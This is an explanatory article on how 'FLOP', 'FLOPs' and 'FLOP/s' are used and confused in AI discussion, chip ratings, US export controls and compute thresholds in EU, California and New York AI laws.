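*Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, a post on the forum LessWrong from October 2022 or earlier, noted that people discussing AI were using "FLOPs" for both total operations and operations per second. It proposed writing "FLOP" for totals and "FLOP/s" for rates instead.

One reply in its favour pointed out that other units are written without a plural s, as in 5 m for five metres or 5 V for five volts. Heim reported that readers often mistook his training compute figures for a measure of performance, meaning a speed. He attributed this partly to the abbreviation and partly to many readers not understanding what the figures measured, so he thought writers should also explain the figures and use plain words such as "quantity" and "performance".

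The most detailed objection came from a commenter who agreed that "FLOPs" was a confusing way to write a rate, like writing "SMs" for SMS, but doubted that the new spelling would catch on. The commenter's reasons were that FLOPS was the standard abbreviation and that people naturally add an s to form a plural. The commenter had seen little confusion, guessed that "FLOPs" increased it by 25 to 50 per cent from a small base, and thought familiar notation mattered more. The commenter suggested that "operations" or "ops" might be better still, because AI chips also do integer arithmetic, which is not floating-point. Heim, too, favoured eventually moving to "OPs" and "OP/s" and stating the number format alongside.

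The argument about integers has since become weaker, at least for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia rates its B200 equally fast on 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers. On its successor, Rubin, the integer rate is 250 trillion operations per second and the floating-point rate is 17.5 quadrillion, 70 times as high.

The prediction about the plural was partly right. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim used "FLOPs" for totals and "FLOPS or FLOPs/s" for rates, and wrote both "TFLOPs/s" and "TFLOP/s" in the same sentence. According to a later comment in the LessWrong thread, he has since recommended FLOP for totals and FLOP/s (or FLOPS) for rates. Epoch AI and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) write FLOP for totals. Our World in Data does too, but it explains that a petaFLOP is "one quadrillion FLOPs".

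Engineers have not adopted this convention. The 2026 guide still recommends "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", and AMD was still using "FLOPs" for speeds in October 2026. "FLOP" in a forecast or a policy paper is therefore almost certainly a total, but "FLOPs" could be a total or a speed.

### A total mistaken for a speed

The LessWrong thread includes a real example of someone confusing a rate with a total. Someone on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an AI research group, had compared the human brain's rate, about 10^16 "flops", with the total needed to train GPT-3, about 10^23 "flops", and called the second "10 million times more than the human brain". The writer concluded that there was already enough computing power for human-level AI and wondered why it had not arrived.

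The same mistake is easy to make with the more careful figures of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3's training and 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Anyone who reads both as rates will conclude that GPT-3 is about 300 million times as fast as a brain. In fact, dividing a total by a rate gives a time:

3.15 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 3.15 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten years.

If the brain estimate is right, a brain performs as many operations in ten years as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A commenter in the thread made the same calculation with the Discord figures and got around 100 days. The answers differ because the Discord user assumed a brain ten times as fast and rounded GPT-3's total down to about a third of its value.

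Comparing speeds requires the rate at which GPT-3 computes in use. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, GPT-3 runs at 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of the estimate for the brain. The misreading therefore makes GPT-3 seem faster than the brain, when at this rate it is slower.

### Working out which quantity a figure means

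For now, a figure of 10^23 or more for a single model has to be a total, because it is too large to be a rate. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list runs LINPACK at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for training with 4-bit numbers, so reaching 10^23 FLOP/s would take about 70 such centres.

Smaller figures are harder to interpret. A figure of 10^18 could be the speed of a leading supercomputer or the total needed to train AlexNet twice. Fifteen "gigaflops" could be the speed of an old processor or the work needed to classify one photograph. Context usually shows whether a figure is a job's total or a machine's rate. Phrases such as "trained with", "a budget of" and "per token" indicate a total, while "peak", "sustained" and "throughput" indicate a rate. An "isoFLOP" curve, for example, compares models trained with the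 same total, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with nine budgets.

A petaflop/s-day is a total number of operations, despite the "per second" in its name. Price comparisons can use either speed or total operations. Heim's "FLOPs/s per $" is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, while the number of operations per dollar depends on how long the hardware runs.

If a source gives other details, arithmetic can confirm whether a figure is a total or a speed. The 2026 guide describes a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The 6ND formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which a cluster that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s would complete in just under ten days. The guide also writes this total as "0.84 YottaFLOPs". With a capital S, it would be a speed about 600 times that of Nvidia's 100-megawatt data centre.

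The word "effective" also changes what is counted. Coefficient Giving defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by a factor for progress in software. If better algorithms halve the arithmetic needed to reach a given ability, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, although the chips performed only 10^25 operations.

### Multiply-adds

Even correctly labelled totals for the same work can differ by a factor of two. Many chips do a multiplication and the addition that follows it in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, and a neural network's computation consists mostly of such pairs. Some people count each pair as one operation, much as numerical analysts did before 1989, and others count it as two, much as analysts did afterwards.

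The original paper on MobileNet V2, a small image classifier, reports 300 million multiply-adds per image. PyTorch's documentation lists the model at 0.3 "GFLOPS", and a user asked in *Questions about TorchVision MobileNet V2 GFLOPS in Pytorch website* why the number was not 0.6. The column probably counts each multiply-add as one operation. PyTorch's figure for AlexNet, 0.71, fits this explanation because it is close to the 0.75 billion multiply-adds that OpenAI used in its own estimate. MobileNet V2 needs about 0.6 billion FLOP per image if additions and multiplications are counted separately.

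Programs that count operations automatically differ in the same way. MMCV, a library for computer vision, includes a *flops counter* that counts a multiply-add as one FLOP, according to a note in its code. Despite its name, *flops counter.pytorch* also counts multiply-adds. PyTorch's built-in counter, *flop_counter.py*, counts each one as two. For b pairs of matrices, of sizes m by k and k by n, it returns b × m × n × 2k. According to a comment beside the formula, 2k should technically be 2k − 1, since adding up k products takes only k − 1 additions. In a discussion of an experimental counter, *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a user found that it was counting multiply-adds and that doubling its results made them match those of XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. The PyTorch project's published table and built-in counter can therefore differ by a factor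 of two for the same model.

Heim thought this factor of two did not matter much for long-run trends in training compute, and he was right, because it equals about five months of growth at the recent rate for frontier language models. It had mattered in his earlier work on small devices, where he needed estimates accurate to well within a factor of ten.

The discrepancy does more harm when someone mixes the two conventions in one calculation. Chipmakers count a fused multiply-add as two operations in their peak rates. If an engineer counts each of a model's multiply-adds as one operation and divides the resulting rate by the advertised peak, a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak will seem to be running at 20 per cent.

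### Square roots and exponentials

When people count additions and multiplications separately, they agree that each is one operation. There is no such agreement for other functions. Numerical analysts often count a square root as one operation, but on Netlib's slide a square root or a division counts as four and a logarithm as eight.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move, publishes two operation counts for the same calculation. According to Folding@home's *FLOPS*, a square root on a graphics chip counts as one operation in the "native" count, because such chips compute certain mathematical functions efficiently. The "x86" count estimates how many operations the work would take on an ordinary Intel-type processor, and there the square root counts as 15. An exponential counts as one operation in the native count and 20 in the x86 count.

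If one instruction in ten is a square root and the rest are additions and multiplications, ten instructions count as 10 native operations and 24 x86 operations. Folding@home puts the overall difference closer to a factor of two, because most of its code is simple arithmetic. On ATI's chips, the x86 count was lower than the native count. The project's program had to calculate each force twice, and its staff left the duplicate work out of the x86 count because it was not useful.

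Differences like these have little effect on the totals for large language models, which do nearly all their arithmetic in matrix multiplications. They can matter for scientific simulations, where exponentials and square roots are more common.

### Precision and sparsity in a chip's ratings

A rate in FLOP/s also depends on how many bits each number has. Nvidia gives these peak rates for a single Rubin chip, which went into full production in 2026.

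| Number format | Peak rate | Multiple of the 64-bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 33 teraflop/s | 1 |
| 32-bit | 130 teraflop/s | 4 |
| 16-bit | 4 petaflop/s | 120 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 petaflop/s | 530 |
| 4-bit, dense | 35 petaflop/s | 1,060 |
| 4-bit, sparse | 50 petaflop/s | 1,500 |

All of these are floating-point operations per second, but operations on numbers with more bits are more demanding. A 4-bit number, for example, can take only 16 different values. At its peak rate for each precision, one Rubin chip would need about 300 years to perform GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in 64-bit arithmetic, two and a half years in 16-bit and three and a half months in 4-bit.

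Comparing AI data centres with supercomputers by their headline figures is therefore misleading. Nvidia's 40,000-chip data centre has a 4-bit rating more than 600 times LineShine's LINPACK result, but the same chips' 64-bit ratings add up to about 1.3 exaflop/s, below the 2.2 that LineShine achieved. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* objects to treating the combined ratings of many processors as a measured result. Combined ratings leave out the time that processors spend waiting for one another, which LINPACK's timing includes.

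Software can make these categories even less clear. Nvidia lists an ordinary 64-bit rate of 33 teraflop/s for Rubin, and a rate of 200 teraflop/s for multiplying 64-bit matrices by emulation. In emulation, the program builds each 64-bit result from calculations on shorter numbers, which the chip handles much faster. The higher figure counts the 64-bit operations that the program imitates, not the operations on shorter numbers that the chip performs.

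The "sparse" rating in the table depends on the data as well as the number format. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a chip can save time by skipping zeros if they occur in a pattern that its circuits can use. Sparse peak rates usually count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which is what the LINPACK organisers wanted to prevent when they banned Strassen's method. Developers normally train on dense matrices, so the dense rate is the right one for estimating training compute or utilization.

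Mixing dense and sparse ratings can make a new chip look slower than an old one. Nvidia's specifications list a 16-bit rate of 32 petaflop/s for a board with eight Rubin chips and 36 petaflop/s for a board with eight of the older B200 chips. According to the footnotes, the first figure is dense and the second is sparse. The B200 board's dense rate is half the listed one, or 18 petaflop/s, so the Rubin board is nearly 1.8 times as fast. Halving a sparse rate does not always give the dense rate. For 4-bit numbers, the dense rate is half the sparse rate on the B200, but 70 per cent of it on Rubin and 75 per cent on the B300.

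Even the dense peak at the right precision is a theoretical limit. Sander therefore distinguishes AMD's "Peak FLOPs" from two measured rates. "Max-Achievable FLOPs" is the highest speed a chip sustains when engineers try matrix multiplications of many sizes. "Typical Attained FLOPs" is the speed it sustains over a set of sizes chosen before the test, so engineers cannot pick the most flattering one.

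## How export rules and AI laws use the unit

Limits in US export rules are mostly rates, because officials rate computers and chips by their theoretical peak speed. They did this long before any lawmaker considered the total number of operations used to train a model. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York use those totals, and an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 used both rates and totals.

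### From theoretical operations to weighted teraflops

Until 2006, whether a computer needed an export licence depended on its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). These operations included integer as well as floating-point arithmetic. For each length of number that a processor could handle, the exporter took its peak rate, R, and adjusted it for the number of bits, WL:

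theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96).

The adjustment counted 64-bit operations at full value, 32-bit operations at two thirds and 8-bit operations at five twelfths. A processor's score was its highest result at any word length. In a machine with several processors, the fastest counted in full and the others only in part. Four identical processors that shared memory and scored 1,000 each had a combined score of 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250. In large machines without shared memory, each processor after the 256th added at most 30 per cent of its own score.

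The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the export controls, explained why it was replacing the old formula in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions that worked on short numbers, and counting these instructions overstated a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The formula also failed to separate clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which the bureau considered more important to national security. Officials had considered counting processors, or including the speed of memory and connections, but such measures were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

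The replacement, adjusted peak performance, came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The measure includes only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, and it counts a multiply-add as two operations. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds the results to get a total in "weighted teraflops". The bureau called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines performed relative to vector machines on real applications. The new limit for complete computers was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 teraflop/s and any other machine at 2.5 teraflop/s.

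To convert some of the lower limits, officials found a chip whose old score matched the old limit, worked out its score in the new unit, and used that as the new limit. An old limit of 6 MTOPS was close to the performance of Intel's 386 processor, so it became 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still includes adjusted peak performance in its official definitions, but the measure is a poor guide to AI chips because it excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits.

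### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips and items for supercomputers to China. Its definition of a supercomputer, which KPMG quotes, requires at least 100 "double-precision (64-bit) petaflops", or at least 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. These petaflops are speeds, although the definition leaves out "per second".

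The 2022 test for individual chips combined processing speed with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. A year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials replaced the test with simpler limits. These depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

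TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-adds per second. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the factor of 2 in 2 × MacTOPS follows the industry convention of counting each multiply-add as two operations, so the result may be the same as the "TOPS or FLOPS on a datasheet". The bureau uses the highest rate that the manufacturer advertises, but if the chip has both dense and sparse rates, it uses the dense one. If a chip works at several precisions, the bureau uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

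The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic or 600 in 8-bit. Nvidia's A100 runs at 312 teraflop/s in 16-bit, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the limit. A Rubin chip has a TPP of 140,000 at either 8 or 4 bits. At 64 bits its TPP is only 2,112, so the chip would fall below the limit if the rule counted only scientific arithmetic.

The three measures value short numbers very differently. The table shows how much one operation counts relative to a 64-bit operation.

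| Measure | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted peak performance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total processing performance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Buyers could easily avoid a limit on each chip's speed by buying more, smaller chips. The rules therefore also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their "performance density", TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and is covered despite its modest speed.

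Two rules from 2026 use the same unit. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. Officials now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's H200 does, and the exporter meets further conditions.

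The other rule, which took effect on 19 November, concerns remote use. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together.

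Twelve million TPP is the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 86 Rubin chips. In 8-bit arithmetic it is 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a customer just below the limit could perform 10^25 FLOP in 77 days at full speed, and 10^26 in a little over two years. At 40 per cent utilization, 10^26 FLOP would take more than five years. The customer could therefore do substantial training, but could not match the scale of the largest known models in any practical time.

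### A total for models and a rate for clusters

Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced thresholds for total operations into American AI policy. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could replace these interim figures.

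A cluster at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, running at full rate, would pass the biological limit in 17 minutes and reach the general model limit of 10^26 FLOP in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40 per cent utilization, it would take 29 days to reach the general limit.

The order did not specify a precision. This omission matters much more for a rate than for a total, because the same model and data need about the same number of operations at any precision, while a chip's speed depends heavily on it. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 2,900 Rubin chips in 4-bit arithmetic, 25,000 in 16-bit and three million in 64-bit. TPP avoids much of this problem by multiplying the rate by the number of bits.

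President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Biden administration had also put a total into the export rules through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of the most advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the requirement applied to models trained with 10^26 or more "operations", a count that included fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) but not the collection and selection of data. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the entry for model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster, so neither of these federal totals remains in force.

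### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that might pose "systemic risks", meaning serious harm across the EU market. If a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes it belongs in this group, and its provider must do more to assess and reduce risks. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

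Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition leaves out integer arithmetic, which the American texts usually include. But it is broader than the engineers' meaning in one respect, because it includes assignments. Read literally, it would count copying a number from one variable to another, which neither LINPACK nor the 6ND formula does, though there is little sign that anyone intends to count copies.

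In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) uses "FLOP" as the short form for a total number of floating-point operations. But WilmerHale's legal advice, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes training compute with a unit of speed, as "the cumulative number of floating point operations per second". A reader who took this literally might compare the threshold with a data centre's rated speed.

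The guidelines also give a lower figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets the "indicative criterion" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission's draft set the figure at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that 10^23 is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, that is about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's experts had looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

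Further rules determine which operations count toward the total. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Developers can make a smaller model by distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger one, or by quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. Both take far less computation than training the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the smaller model's total must include the computation that went into the original.

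A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as all of Beam's pretraining and far more than most companies will use to adapt a model.

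### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording and threshold as the revoked executive order. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), developers must count the operations used in the first training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant changes to the model. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

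An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that exceeded the same total and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and from 2027 a new state body would have set the figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 covered models only if they used 10^26 "computational operations" and cost more than $100 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that it also covered models distilled from these at a cost of more than $5 million. Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New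 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended definition uses California's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", and includes later training as well as the original run.

| Text | Training total | Integer operations | Later training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Count | Not specified | Revoked January 2025 |
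| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Outside the definition | Counts | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Count | Counts | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Count | Counts | Applies from January 2027 |

### Whether the count belongs in law

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training starts, outsiders can check it at least roughly, and the main way to reduce it is to train less, which usually makes the model worse. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A single H100 chip running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilization would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost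 about $140 million.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the count as a first filter, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would use it to find the models that deserve a closer look, then base any demanding requirements on tests of what those models can do.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker doubts that training-compute thresholds filter models well, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her reason is that better data, better algorithms and extra computation after training all improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. The paper gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B also used only about a fifth of the training compute, 7 × 10^23 FLOP against 3.8 ×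 10^24. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines several signs of risk.

Later evidence supports Hooker on this point. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with what was probably less training compute, and reinforcement learning has made the total harder to establish. For example, Beam's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the chips that ran its reinforcement learning averaged about 11 per cent of their peak over the four weeks, the two stages together would pass the threshold. The model's legal status could therefore depend on a utilization figure that outsiders do not have.

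Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, training compute at the frontier rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a threshold that only the leading developers cross will soon cover many others. When the Commission's guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they let developers reach a given ability with less compute and so stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold to keep up with growth would leave even more capable models below it.

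The EU's arrangement answers part of the criticism because its threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 is harmless, and the Commission can designate one below it. The Commission can also amend the figure to reflect better algorithms and hardware. California's law is more rigid. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. *California SB 53* (2025) kept the 10^26 figure, but states that models from smaller companies, or "behind the frontier", may pose catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

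Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate companies, rather than single models, according to features such as total spending on AI research and development. This approach fits Epoch AI's finding that final training runs account for less than half of such spending. It would also prevent a company from escaping regulation by splitting its work among several models. However, regulators would have to audit research budgets, and companies can classify their spending in many ways.

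*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, reached a conclusion similar to Heim and Koessler's. It favoured training compute over other measures of a model's cost, but recommended combining it with other criteria for most purposes. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.
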